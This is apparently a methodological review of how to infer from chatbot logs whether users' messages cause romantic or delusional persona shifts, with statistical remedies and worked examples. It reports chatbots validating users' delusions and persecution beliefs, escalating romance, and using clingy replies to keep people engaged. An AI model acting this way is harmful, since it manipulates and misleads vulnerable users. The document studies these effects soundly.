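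They studied descriptions, not conversations, so they measured no contingencies, but their findings matter for anyone who wants to do so. A conversation on Character.ai usually opens with the character's greeting, so the chatbot has a persona before the user types anything. If a user says "I love you" to a chatbot playing a mafia boyfriend and it says the same back, it has not shifted from a default assistant to a lover.

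In companion app logs, a high baseline also limits how far probability ratios can rise. If a boyfriend character replies romantically to 80% of ordinary messages, the ratio for a declaration of love can't exceed 1.25. An analyst could learn more by grouping characters according to their greeting and description, then measuring how often those with no romantic element turn romantic after a declaration. The analyst could also count how often characters drop the role and answer as an AI system.

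Differences in popularity also make sampling difficult. The median character in the popular group had 28.8 million interactions, about 36,000 times as many as the median in the random sample. If researchers sampled messages at random from the whole platform, they would mostly measure a few very popular characters, but if they weighted characters equally, most of their data would come from characters that few people use.

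The Reddit posts suggest that people disagree about which persona shifts are unwanted. Some users complained that chatbots made a role-play too sexual or violent, while many complained that the chatbots didn't go far enough. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by the rate of romantic replies unless they also code what the user wanted.

### Comparing users instead of messages

Some researchers have compared types of user rather than the messages that precede persona shifts. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,166 Reddit users who often posted in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices with 18,596 who posted about subjects such as cooking or engineering and never in mental health forums. The researchers matched the groups on writing style, topics and number of posts.

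They had no chat logs for these people, so they gave GPT-5-nano five of each person's posts and told it to imitate the author. This simulated user then talked to GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B for 34 turns. A classifier trained on Reddit posts gave each turn a DelusionScore, its estimate of the probability that the text was delusion-related. Scores rose during conversations with simulated users from the first group and stayed level or fell in the control group. The average increase was 233% relative to the controls.

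The rise shows that the two groups' conversations developed differently, but not which messages caused the change. GPT-5-nano may have exaggerated its character as the conversation went on, whatever the other model wrote. Having the simulated users reply to neutral text would help to test this. In the study's closest comparison, the researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies according to the current score. Scores then rose much less, so the chatbot's replies do affect the conversation, at least with a simulated user.

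Shimgekar and colleagues took some of the control conversations from public collections of real chats, so part of the contrast may be between simulated and real people. The forums for the first group included ones about depersonalisation and excessive daydreaming, and people with those experiences usually know that what they feel or imagine isn't real. Two people who labelled 100 of the posts by hand agreed with the forum-based labels 80% of the time. The classifier's 93% accuracy therefore measures how well it predicts which kind of forum a post came from, more than how well it recognises delusions.

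*Bonding with AI* (Xu) used three months of real conversations between 8,631 people and their AI companions, and scored each pair for intimacy, passion and commitment. Scores for whole pairs can show whether affectionate users tend to have affectionate companions, but not who became affectionate first.

A user behavior and a chatbot behavior can be perfectly associated across whole conversations but unassociated from turn to turn. For example, if declarations of love and romantic replies occur in the same 100 of 1,000 conversations and in no others, the association across conversations is perfect, even if romantic replies within those 100 are no more likely after a declaration than after any other message.

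### What laboratories found in their own traffic

AI companies have the logs that would best answer the question, because they hold complete conversations from users who were not selected because they had been harmed. So far they have mostly published how common certain kinds of conversation are. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and MIT, used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional engagement in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. The study also included a 28-day randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people. In both parts, very heavy use was associated with more self-reported signs of dependence.

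Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude as affective, meaning people sought emotional support, advice or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. The last figure describes Claude's responses, but it covers whole conversations and doesn't distinguish between kinds of user message.

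In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic researchers and their co-authors checked 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that Claude might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and higher rates in conversations about relationships or lifestyle. In some of the worst examples, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them or that they had a special identity. Again, these results show only that topic and risk occur together within conversations. A chatbot might be more likely to validate a claim about a relationship than one about software, or people might make more such claims when they talk about relationships.

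### Why the base rates are so far apart

In the donated logs, 21.5% of chatbot messages were romantic, while companionship and role-play appeared in less than 0.5% of Claude conversations. The numbers differ partly because the Stanford-led team looked for people with troubling conversations, while Anthropic sampled from all users. The products also differ, since most of the donated messages with a known model came from GPT-4o.

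A rate per message also can't be compared directly with a rate per conversation, even for the same chatbot, because a conversation, like a long window, is more likely than a single message to contain at least one romantic reply.

The choice of denominator also matters. Companionship and role-play make up just under 0.5% of all Claude conversations, but up to 17% of the affective ones. The smaller figure is relevant to how many users are affected, and the larger one to what happens when someone comes to a chatbot for emotional reasons.

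These differences limit how far findings from the donated logs apply to ordinary use. Suppose a user's romantic message multiplied the odds of a romantic reply by 7.4 everywhere. In the donated logs, that raises the probability of a romantic reply from 52% to 89%. With a base rate of 0.5%, the probability would rise about sevenfold but still reach only 3.6%.

There is no strong reason to expect the same odds ratio in companion apps and ordinary assistants, and it could be much larger in ordinary assistants. People rarely say "I love you" to an ordinary assistant, so the few who do may be in conversations where the chatbot is already affectionate. A company could check this by separately analyzing the conversations in which the chatbot was romantic before the user said it.

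## Why a contingency in logs may not be an effect of the user's message

An analyst who combines users' logs can find a strong contingency simply because the users differ, even if no chatbot ever responded to what its user had just written.

Users A and B each send 1,000 messages. Half of A's messages are romantic, and A gets romantic replies 80% of the time. Only 2% of B's messages are romantic, and B gets romantic replies 4% of the time. For both users, the reply rate is the same whatever the message was. The table gives expected counts, so some aren't whole numbers.

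| | Romantic messages | Romantic replies to them | Other messages | Romantic replies to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 500 | 400 (80%) | 500 | 400 (80%) |
| User B | 20 | 0.8 (4%) | 980 | 39.2 (4%) |
| Both | 520 | 400.8 (77%) | 1,480 | 439.2 (30%) |

Neither user's log contains any contingency, but the pooled figures are 77% after romantic messages and 30% after other messages, an odds ratio of about 8. This happens because nearly all the romantic messages come from user A, whose chatbot is romantic regardless of the message, while most of the other messages come from user B.

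A contingency in combined logs may be a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups. *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) gives an example. Alice and Bob exchange only short statements in one conversation and only long ones in another, perhaps because the topics differ. When the two conversations are combined, Alice and Bob seem to match each other's length from turn to turn, although both may only be responding to the topic.

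### Pooling in the donated logs

The donated logs could produce the same illusion. One participant supplied 31% of the messages, and romantic messages make up 21.5% of all chatbot messages but average only 9.1% per participant. For users' messages, the corresponding figures are 13.6% and 5.8%.

Moore and colleagues pooled all the logs to estimate that a user's romantic message multiplied the odds of chatbot romance by 7.4. The published totals don't rule out that pooling produced this entire figure. If all the romance, from both parties, came from users who supplied 32% of the messages, about 67% of the replies in their logs would be romantic. If those romantic replies were distributed at random, the chance that at least one of the next two replies was romantic would be 1 − 0.33², or 89%, which is also the probability implied by the 7.4. If this group consisted of two or three users, the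 averages per participant would also be close to the published 9.1% and 5.8%.

In the real logs, 14 participants received at least five romantic messages, and the chatbots probably did respond to what users wrote. But the pooled odds ratio doesn't measure how much of the contingency came from those responses.

### Comparing each user with themselves

The simplest remedy is to make a separate table for each user and then combine the results. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published a standard formula for this in 1959:

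combined odds ratio = Σ (a × d / n) / Σ (b × c / n)

For each user, *a* is the number of romantic messages that got a romantic reply and *b* is the number that didn't. The same counts for other messages are *c* and *d*, and *n* is the total of all four counts. For users A and B, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the combined odds ratio is 1, as it should be.

An analyst can also make a table for each conversation, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant within it, such as a fixed system prompt. But many conversations then drop out. Half of the donated conversations have no more than about seven exchanges, and a conversation in which every reply is romantic, or none is, adds nothing to either sum, so the result describes only conversations in which the chatbot changed its tone.

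Research on couples shows how different the two kinds of comparison can be. *Analyzing Dyadic Sequence Data* (Fuchs, Nussbeck and colleagues, 2017) used recordings of 64 couples in which the woman had just gone through a stressful test. For each ten-second interval over eight minutes, coders noted whether she communicated stress and whether her partner gave support. Across couples, the two frequencies correlated at 0.86, but that could mean that some couples talked longer about the test.

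They then fitted a separate regression for each couple, predicting his support from what both partners had done in the previous interval, and averaged the results. The odds of his support were about four times as high when she had communicated stress in the previous interval as when she hadn't. The published figure is 2.0 because their model compares each case with the midpoint between the two.

Separate regressions need a lot of data from every user. A multilevel model estimates all the users together but gives each one a separate starting level:

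log odds of a romantic reply = αᵤ + β × (m − m̄ᵤ) + γ × m̄ᵤ

Here *m* is 1 if the message is romantic and 0 if not, m̄ᵤ is the share of the user's messages that are romantic, and αᵤ is the user's starting level. The coefficient β compares a user's romantic messages with the same user's other messages, while γ compares affectionate users with less affectionate ones. In data from many users like A and B, β would be about 0 and γ would be large. A single coefficient for *m* would mix the two comparisons.

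Researchers who survey couples often separate changes within a person from differences between people by subtracting each person's average from their answers. *Motivational Interdependence in Couple Relationships* does this with up to 140 survey responses from each partner. *A Relational Turbulence Theory Perspective on Interpersonal Conflict* does too, and also includes the averages as separate predictors.

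The model can also let β vary between users, which is sensible because the contingency may depend on the base rate. In the couples' data, when partners communicated stress and gave support more often overall, these behaviours depended less on what happened in the previous interval. A chatbot that is romantic most of the time may likewise respond less to any one message.

Mehta and colleagues analysed delusional messages in the donated logs with a multilevel model. Without any influence from earlier delusional messages, the probability of a delusional reply was about 7% for a typical user, 3% for a user one standard deviation below the average and 15% for a user one standard deviation above it. They cautioned that 19 participants are few for estimating such differences. Fuchs and colleagues cite simulations in which standard errors for this kind of variation were too small with fewer than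 50 groups and accurate with 100.

### Nineteen people, or fewer

Pooling also makes a result look too precise. If romance varies mostly between users, the precision of a pooled rate depends on the number of users and how evenly they contribute messages. A standard approximation for the effective number of users is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of the messages. For the donated logs this gives about 6.5, so a pooled rate is roughly as precise as one from six or seven users with logs of equal length.

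A bootstrap accounts for this if it resamples whole participants instead of conversations. The participant who supplied 31% of the messages is missing from about 36% of the samples, so if the result depends on that person, the interval will be wide. Mehta and colleagues used this method for some of their estimates. For example, they estimated that users' delusional messages raised the log odds of a delusional reply by an average of 0.24, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.48.

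Resampling does not remove confounding. With a thousand users like A and a thousand like B, the bootstrap would give a narrow interval around an odds ratio of 8, even though no individual message affected whether a chatbot's persona shifted.

### A persona that was already there

Comparisons within a user or conversation can still mislead if the chatbot had already taken on the persona before the message. Fuchs and colleagues published one couple's counts, which show how large this problem can be. The man gave support in 24 of the 29 intervals after his partner communicated stress, but in only 6 of the other 18, an odds ratio of 9.6. The next table also accounts for what he was already doing.

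| His previous interval | Her previous interval | Intervals in which he then gave support |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Stress | 23 of 27 |
| Support | No stress | 3 of 4 |
| No support | Stress | 1 of 2 |
| No support | No stress | 3 of 14 |

Once he was giving support, he usually kept giving it. Using the Mantel–Haenszel formula to combine the odds ratios for the two kinds of previous interval reduces the figure from 9.6 to 2.5. Even 2.5 is very uncertain, because there were only two intervals in which she had communicated stress and he had not been giving support.

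For a chatbot, the equivalent is to condition on its previous reply. Granger causality uses the same idea to test whether one series helps predict a second beyond what the second's own past predicts. But one previous reply may not be enough. A chatbot playing a boyfriend can answer a question about pasta in a neutral tone and then call the user "my love" in its next reply. If the analyst looks only at the reply about pasta, the persona will seem to have started in the reply after it. Recording whether any of the last ten replies was romantic would catch this case but would still miss some personas.

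Sometimes the chatbot makes the first advance. It might tell a user "I think I'm falling for you", the user might say something similar, and the chatbot might then send another romantic message. A table of user messages and replies would show the last two messages as a romantic reply to a romantic message, even though the chatbot started the romance. This may have happened with the screenwriter whose romantic feelings followed the chatbot's love letters.

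*Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) describes the same problem in crisis counselling by text message. Counsellors say "you're welcome" after people thank them, so the phrase will occur more often in successful conversations, but telling counsellors to say it more would not make more conversations succeed.

Zhang and colleagues measured each counsellor's habits in half of their conversations and the outcomes in the other half. Before the split, counsellors who tended to have long conversations had seemed much better at bringing them to a proper close. Most of this association disappeared after the split, because it had come from abandoned conversations being shorter by definition. When the researchers also compared only counsellors working the same shifts, the remaining association was no longer statistically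 significant.

Splitting the conversations into two sets works less well for chatbot logs, because the sets must be independent and saved memory or pasted instructions can link a user's chats. The split also can't show what happens after a particular message, only whether affectionate users tend to have romantic chatbots.

A more direct approach is to analyse only the start of the romance. The analyst keeps the exchanges before which neither party has been romantic in that conversation and calculates

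h(t) = P(first romantic reply at exchange t | no romance from either party before exchange t)

for exchanges in which the user declares love and for those in which the user doesn't, at the same point in the conversation. This excludes every case in which the chatbot had already made an advance. It also discards most of the data, leaving at most one first declaration per conversation. And it depends on the codes: if "I'll always be here for you" doesn't count as romance, the chatbot may have been encouraging the user for some time before the recorded start.

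### Instructions, memory and new models

Something earlier in the context can make both the user and the chatbot more romantic. Suppose the user proposes a role-play between lovers halfway through a conversation of 200 exchanges. Before that, neither party is romantic. Afterwards, 80% of the user's messages and 90% of the replies are romantic, but the replies don't depend on the message just before them. Over the whole conversation, romantic replies still follow 90% of the user's romantic messages and only 15% of the others.

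Across the whole conversation, 72 of the 80 romantic messages get a romantic reply (90%), compared with 18 of the other 120 (15%). The odds ratio is 51, even though all the data come from one user's conversation. In the second half alone, both kinds of message get a romantic reply 90% of the time.

Shuffling labels within a conversation doesn't establish that the user's message caused the shift. Gao and colleagues shuffled one speaker's utterances within each dialogue, using transcripts from the US Supreme Court and discussions between Wikipedia editors. The match in length between utterances and replies fell significantly, so fixed differences between dialogues could not explain all of the match. But they point out that a change during the dialogue could produce the same result, because shuffling also destroys the order of the utterances.

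In the role-play example, shuffling would mix messages from before and after the proposal, so the observed odds ratio would look far too large to be due to chance. Shifting all the labels by a random number of turns would have the same problem. The analyst needs to shuffle separately before and after the role-play starts, which means coding where it starts and ends.

An analyst can account for an instruction that affects the chatbot's persona only if the instruction is in the log. One donor's log includes a request that the chatbot play a prophet and help write mystical texts, but a hidden system prompt or a saved memory may not appear in a log. Comparing turns within a conversation removes the effect of such hidden text if the effect stays constant, but not if it varies, as when an instruction tells the chatbot to become warmer as the user opens up.

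Personas can also carry over from one conversation to the next when users paste in text that describes them. The model Mehta and colleagues used resets all earlier influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so it would count a persona carried over this way as new. Analysts can at least search for long passages that recur at the start of conversations and report the results with and without those conversations.

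Updates to the model create a similar problem over months. In another hypothetical log, a user sends 1,000 messages to an early model, and 5% of both the messages and the replies are romantic. The company then releases a warmer model, and in the next 1,000 exchanges, 40% of the messages and 50% of the replies are romantic. Under each model, whether a reply is romantic is unrelated to whether the message just before it was. But in the pooled log, 45% of replies to romantic messages are romantic, compared with 22% of replies to other messages, an odds ratio of 2.8.

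The donated logs contain many changes of model. For the 11 participants whose models are known, the logs cover between 346 and 1,006 days, and each participant's most-used model wrote between 67% and 96% of the replies that can be matched to a model. Separate estimates for each model would help, but a company can also update a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in March 2025. Breaking the results down by month as well would catch some of these updates. The R package *LagSequential*, available on R-universe, includes the tests of stationarity and homogeneity described earlier. A significant result would show that the pattern changed, but not whether a new model caused the change.

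A contingency can also arise from message length alone, which is easier to overlook. If romantic messages tend to be long and long messages tend to get long replies, the replies to romantic messages will tend to have more room for an affectionate phrase. Gao and colleagues found this kind of effect in the Supreme Court transcripts. Lawyers seemed to copy judges' use of pronouns, articles and auxiliary verbs, but adjusting for the length of the reply made the association about five to seven times weaker. Coding romance sentence by sentence, or comparing replies of similar length, would show whether length matters in chatbot logs.

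### The replies users keep and the conversations they continue

Users influence which replies end up in the log. In the earlier example, users regenerated unromantic replies, which raised the share of romantic replies in the log from 30% to 66%. If users do this only after declaring love, they also create a contingency. The model still has a 30% chance of replying romantically to any message, but 66% of the logged replies to declarations are romantic, compared with 30% of the other replies, an odds ratio of about 4.5.

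When a user regenerates a reply until they get one they like, the final branch of the conversation contains only the reply they chose. If the log keeps the abandoned branches, analysts can correct for this by counting the model's first reply to each message. Editing causes the same problem, because a user who gets a refusal may reword a declaration of love until it works, and the final branch then contains only the wording that succeeded. Even if the log keeps every branch, the rest of the conversation follows from the reply the user chose, so the chatbot's later romance partly reflects that choice.

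Users also decide whether to repeat a message, and that decision can depend on the chatbot's reply. Suppose a user declares love in each of 100 conversations. In half of them the chatbot always returns the declaration, and in the other half it always declines. The users who are turned down drop the subject, while the others each declare their love nine more times. The log then contains 550 declarations, 500 of which (91%) got a romantic reply, but only 50% of first declarations did.

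This kind of selection is plausible because chatbots' replies affect whether people stay. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a single clingy reply kept some people typing. Giving each conversation equal weight, or counting only the first declaration in each, reduces the problem, but neither accounts for people who gave up on a distant chatbot and so never had a long log to donate.

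### When an adjustment removes the effect

Adjusting for everything in the log to remove confounding can also remove some or all of the effect being measured, because the log includes replies that came after the user's message. Suppose a researcher decides at random whether a conversation starts with a declaration of love. The chatbot's first reply is romantic 60% of the time after a declaration and 10% of the time otherwise. The second reply depends only on the first, and is romantic 80% of the time if the first one was and 5% if it wasn't. The declaration therefore raises the chance of a romantic second reply from 12.5% to 50%, but an analysis that adjusts for the first reply would find no effect.

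The declaration raises the probability that the second reply is romantic from 12.5% to 50%. Because the researcher assigned the declarations at random, this difference is a real effect. But among conversations in which the first reply was romantic, the second is romantic 80% of the time with or without a declaration. Among the rest, the figure is 5% in both cases. Adjusting for the first reply therefore removes the difference, because the declaration affected the second reply only through the first.

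Adjusting for whether the first reply was romantic can also bias an analysis of logs. If the first reply was romantic without the user declaring love, something else probably caused it, such as an affectionate note in the chatbot's memory. That note may keep later replies romantic too. Comparing these conversations with ones in which a declaration prompted the romance could therefore make declarations appear to reduce later romance.

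To estimate the effect of a single message, analysts adjust for what came before it and not for what came after. This rule does not work when a user declares love several times, because the chatbot's reply to the first declaration is part of that declaration's effect but also influences whether the user makes a second one. Adjusting for that reply in the usual way would bias an estimate of the two declarations' combined effect, and so would ignoring it.

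Marginal structural models, which the epidemiologist James Robins developed, deal with this situation. A well-known application was to HIV treatment, where a low count of immune cells led doctors to prescribe a drug and the drug then affected later counts. Instead of comparing only cases with the same earlier results, the analyst gives each case a weight:

weight = 1 / P(the kind of message the user actually sent | everything relevant before it)

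For example, in the 400 hypothetical messages from the section on sequential analysis, users wrote romantically after 35 of the chatbot's 65 romantic replies but after only 15 of its 335 other replies. The analyst gives each of those 35 messages a weight of 65/35, or 1.9, and each of the 15 a weight of 335/15, or 22.3, and weights the remaining messages in the same way. In the weighted data, users are equally likely to write romantically whether or not the chatbot's previous reply was romantic. The probability of a romantic reply is then 19% after a romantic message and 16% after any other, compared with 60% and 10% before weighting.

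For a single message, ordinary adjustment for the previous reply can give the same answer as weighting. Weighting is more useful for a series of messages, because it balances what came before each one without holding the chatbot's later replies constant. The estimate therefore still includes the effect that the first message had through the reply it prompted.

However, the weights can be very unstable. Only one of the 15 heavily weighted messages got a romantic reply. If two had, the 19% would have been 25%. For a series of messages, the analyst multiplies the weights, so three such messages in a row would have a combined weight of about 11,000. Analysts modify the weights to make them less extreme, but no weighting can help if users never declare love in some situations.

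The method also assumes that the log contains everything that influenced both the user's messages and the replies. Hidden prompts and uncoded role-play violate that assumption. This is the main reason to test the same messages in experiments where the researcher controls the context, such as replay.

### What a log study should report

Readers can judge whether a contingency might be an effect of the user's message if a study reports:

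- how it found its users, how many there are, and what share of the messages the largest contributor supplied
- the counts behind each probability, both pooled and for each user, and which messages it used for comparison
- the contingency within users and within conversations, alongside the pooled figure
- the result separately for cases in which the chatbot was and was not already in the persona
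- how often the first declaration in a conversation got a romantic reply when neither party had been romantic before
- which role-play requests, saved instructions and pasted persona texts the coders could see, and how the result changes without those conversations
- how it handled regenerated replies and edited messages, and the result using only the model's first reply to each message
- the result for each model and period, and how many replies have no known model or date
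- the labelling error rates after each kind of user message
- intervals from resampling whole users and, for any shuffling test, what the shuffle kept in place
- every variable it adjusted for, and whether each came before or after the user's message

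## Models of mutual influence over many turns

A chatbot can stay romantic for hours because the user keeps reviving the romance, or because its own earlier replies keep it going. The three-message windows in the log study can't be used to distinguish these cases. Suppose in one log the chatbot is romantic only when the user's latest message was, and the user declares love almost every time. In another log, the user declared love on the first day and the chatbot has been romantic ever since, whatever the user types. Nearly every chatbot message is romantic in both logs, so nearly every declaration has a romantic reply within three messages.

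The two logs differ only in the rare exchanges where the user writes something other than a romantic message, and a window that starts with a romantic message leaves these exchanges out. To use them, an analyst needs a model that predicts every message from everything both parties wrote before it.

Mehta and colleagues fitted such a model to the donated logs to study delusions rather than romance. Their outcome is whether a message sincerely endorses an impossible or extremely implausible idea.

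### Four pathways

The model has four pathways of influence: from the user to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the user, and from each party to itself. Each pathway has a running score, *z*, which starts at zero in every conversation and changes as follows:

z(t) = e^(−λ) × [z(t − 1) + u(t)]

Here *t* counts the messages of the party whose behaviour the model predicts, and *u*(t) is the number of new delusional messages from the party exerting the influence, which is 0 or 1 when the two alternate. The score therefore rises after a delusional message and then fades at a rate set by λ, with a half-life of ln 2 / λ.

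The scores then enter a logistic equation:

log odds of a delusional reply = α + β₁ × z(user to chatbot) + β₂ × z(chatbot to itself)

A matching equation predicts the user's messages. The baseline α and the coefficients β can differ between participants, and the model estimates the average and spread of each.

In Mehta and colleagues' model, *z* is a count of earlier delusional messages that gives older ones less weight. They call it a latent state, but anyone with the labels and the value of λ can calculate it exactly. The count can't include a system prompt or a saved memory, however much either affects the conversation.

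The estimates come from 390,447 messages by 19 users and their chatbots. The last three columns follow from the published coefficients and half-lives.

| Pathway | Coefficient (β) | Half-life | Log odds added to the next message | Next message's odds multiplied by | Log odds added over all later messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 replies | 1.26 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 user messages | 0.53 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
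| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 replies | 0.95 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 user messages | 0.76 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The equation shrinks each new influence once before using it, so the 5.68 overstates the effect of the user's message on the next reply. With a half-life of 0.46 replies, only 22% is left by then. The message therefore adds 5.68 × 0.22, or 1.26, to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 3.5 rather than the roughly 290 that 5.68 would imply. That is still the largest immediate effect of the four, though not by much. One reply later, the user's message adds only 0.28, while a delusional reply from the chatbot still adds 0.72 at the same distance.

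### One sequence by hand

For a typical user, the baseline probability of a delusional reply was about 7%, or log odds of −2.59. Suppose the user endorses a delusion only in the opening message, but the chatbot endorses it in every reply.

| Reply | Added by the user's message | Added by the chatbot's earlier replies | Log odds | Probability of a delusional reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0 | −1.33 | 21% |
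| 2 | 0.28 | 0.95 | −1.36 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 1.67 | −0.86 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 2.22 | −0.36 | 41% |

For reply 3, the chatbot's score is 0.76 × (0.76 + 1) = 1.34, and multiplying by 1.25 gives 1.67. The user's message has almost no direct effect by then, but the probability is higher than it was right after that message. If the run continued, the probability would level off at about 80%. If the chatbot had not endorsed the delusion in its first reply, the probability for its second would have been only 9%.

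Such runs seldom start from a single message, because multiplying the four probabilities gives about a 1 in 190 chance. In the real logs, users kept contributing, and each delusional reply also made the user's next message more likely to be delusional.

### How good the evidence for feedback is

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbot influenced the user or only echoed delusions that would have developed in the same way without it. They refitted the model without the chatbot's influence on the user, which removed three parameters: the average coefficient, its spread and its decay rate. The fuller model fitted better, with a chi-squared statistic of 2,988 on three degrees of freedom, where the threshold for significance at the 5% level is 7.8.

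The statistic is so large partly because there are about 181,000 user messages. On average, the fuller model gave the observed labels a probability about 0.8% higher per message. So the chatbot's earlier messages almost certainly help to predict the user's, but only a little for a typical message.

Mehta and colleagues also calculated how much influence had built up at each point in the conversations. On average, the chatbot's earlier replies added 1.09 to the log odds of a delusional reply (95% interval 0.77 to 1.40). For delusional user messages, the user's own earlier messages added an average of 0.39 to the log odds, and the chatbot's added 0.38. In about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its earlier replies multiplied the odds by more than 7.4. Users' own earlier messages had that much effect in fewer than 3% of user messages.

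The coefficients and half-lives explain only part of this gap, since a delusional message adds 3.9 in total along the chatbot's pathway to itself and 3.0 along the user's. The chatbots probably also endorsed delusions more often, which would have kept raising their scores. When the chatbot's influence on itself was high, it tended to stay high for up to 17 replies, at least in conversations where one party had endorsed delusions three or more times. Repetition explains this persistence too, because only about 1% of a single message's influence would be left after 17 replies.

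The latest version of the paper estimates the model by numerical integration, and the team recalculated the fit on a finer grid to check its numerical accuracy. This check doesn't test the assumption that influence fades at a constant rate. The model also treats the LLM judge's labels as exact, although human raters agreed with only 67% of its flags for user delusions and 75% of those for chatbot delusions. The model includes only endorsements, so it can't show what happens after a chatbot disagrees. The team has released the delusion labels, though not the message text, so other researchers can try different models on them.

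### What this would mean for personas

If persona shifts work the same way, a user's declaration of love would start the shift and the chatbot's own affectionate replies would sustain it. A three-message window would catch most of the declaration's direct effect but miss most of what followed. Changing the subject might not be enough to bring the old assistant back, because the affectionate replies would still be in the context.

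Mehta and colleagues did not test this. They mention attachment to chatbots only as a risk that similar models could help monitor. Sentience claims come closest to what they measured, because believing them can count as a delusion. Romance and role adoption need not involve a false belief. Romance may also depend more on the latest message, since "I love you" invites an immediate answer more than a theory of faster-than-light travel does.

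Even for delusions, "starts" slightly overstates what the model shows. The model uses the same coefficient for a user's message whether the chatbot has never endorsed a delusion or has done so fifty times. Fitting it separately to exchanges before the chatbot's first endorsement would show whether users' messages have the same effect at that stage.

### Granger causality and hidden causes

By "influence", Mehta and colleagues mean that one party's past messages help to predict the other's. The economist Clive Granger proposed this idea in 1969. *Advances in causal discovery methods for ecological time series* breaks his definition into two principles: a cause comes before its effect, and it carries information about the effect that nothing else does. For two series of measurements, a common score is

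F(chatbot to user) = ln(error variance using the user's past alone / error variance using both pasts)

A score above zero means that the chatbot's past improves the prediction. With yes-or-no labels, a likelihood-ratio test does the same job.

Granger's definition required comparing predictions made with and without the candidate cause, given all other information in the universe. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (Winkler, Panknin and colleagues, 2015) points out that analysts commonly use only the pasts of the two series. A common cause outside the two series can then make it look as if one influences the other.

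Suppose an uncoded role-play covers half of the exchanges in a log and rarely starts or stops. During it, 60% of the user's messages and 60% of the replies are romantic. Outside it, 10% of each are. Neither party responds to the other at all. Now take only the cases where the user's last message was not romantic:

- If the chatbot's last reply was romantic, there is a 73% chance that the role-play is under way, so the user's next message has a 46% chance of being romantic.
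- If the reply was not romantic, those chances are 16% and 18%.

The chatbot's reply therefore "Granger-causes" the user's next message without affecting it, and the same calculation works in the other direction. Including more of the user's earlier messages would narrow the gap, because they also indicate whether the role-play is under way. But as long as the role-play can start or stop at any time, the chatbot's latest reply will still add some information.

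Labelling errors have a similar effect. Winkler and colleagues note that two noisy sensors recording the same signal help predict each other. A user might hint at a delusion too vaguely for the judge to flag it, and the chatbot might restate it plainly. If the user's next message is delusional too, the chatbot's reply will have predicted it, even if the user never read the reply. This could account for some of the 2,988.

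Apparent influence in both directions could still come from a hidden cause. *Causality Networks* (2014) reports that, in physical systems, an unobserved common cause is more likely to look like two-way feedback than like one-way influence. *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) suggests discarding two-way results as a safeguard, although this also discards some real effects. Doing so here would discard the main finding, since the feedback theory predicts two-way influence.

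Another check is to repeat the analysis with the messages in reverse order. If the order matters, this should weaken or reverse the apparent influence. In the role-play example, reversing the log leaves the 46% and 18% unchanged, which correctly suggests that neither party is leading the other. Winkler and colleagues proved that this kind of comparison finds the right direction when influence runs one way in a linear system. Their proof doesn't cover two-way influence between yes-or-no labels, so the check would be more useful for showing that a party only appears to lead than for confirming that each party influences the other.

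### Hidden states or self-exciting messages

The role-play example is a simple hidden Markov model. It moves between states that nobody observes, whereas the Markov chains described earlier move between coded messages. In each state, each party has a fixed probability of writing a romantic message.

*Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) applies a hidden Markov model to emotion in consultations. The measurements in each state vary around that state's average. The analyst chooses the number of states, estimates the probabilities and then finds the most likely sequence of states. For chatbot logs, the states might be "assistant" and "lover". In this model, once the state is known, the previous message adds nothing to the prediction.

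A Hawkes process makes the opposite assumption, that each event itself makes further events more likely. Seismologists use it for aftershocks. In its common form,

rate at time t = base rate + Σ jump × e^(−decay × time since event)

with the sum taken over all earlier events. Dividing the jump by the decay gives the average number of further events that each event sets off directly. If that number is 0.8, one event leads to a cluster of five on average, counting itself. At 1 or above, the activity doesn't die down. The model of delusions is a close relative, but it counts messages instead of minutes and adds to the log odds instead of the rate.

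Daw, Castellanos and colleagues (2020), in *The Co-Production of Service*, fitted two-party Hawkes models to nearly 5 million messages between customers and human agents at a telecommunications company. In these models, each message could prompt more messages from either party, and the timing of the next message depended on the whole history of the conversation, not only the latest message. Customers were slower to respond but had more influence on the exchange in the long run, whereas Mehta and colleagues found that users' influence on chatbots was brief. The two results are compatible because the contact-centre models predict the timing of messages, while the delusion model predicts their content.

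A model that leaves out one source of influence can overstate another. *The Bayesian Echo Chamber* (2014) describes a Hawkes model of group discussion that rules out self-excitation (a speaker's earlier turns making their own later turns more likely) because its purpose is to measure influence between people. In a chatbot log, that restriction could make the user's messages appear to cause romantic replies that the chatbot's own earlier replies were sustaining.

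Hidden states and self-excitation can be hard to tell apart in logs because both produce long runs of romantic messages. Replaying a conversation with an edited history should help distinguish them. If an instruction in the system prompt keeps the chatbot romantic, deleting one affectionate reply from the context should change little, but deleting several should weaken the romance if the replies themselves sustain it.

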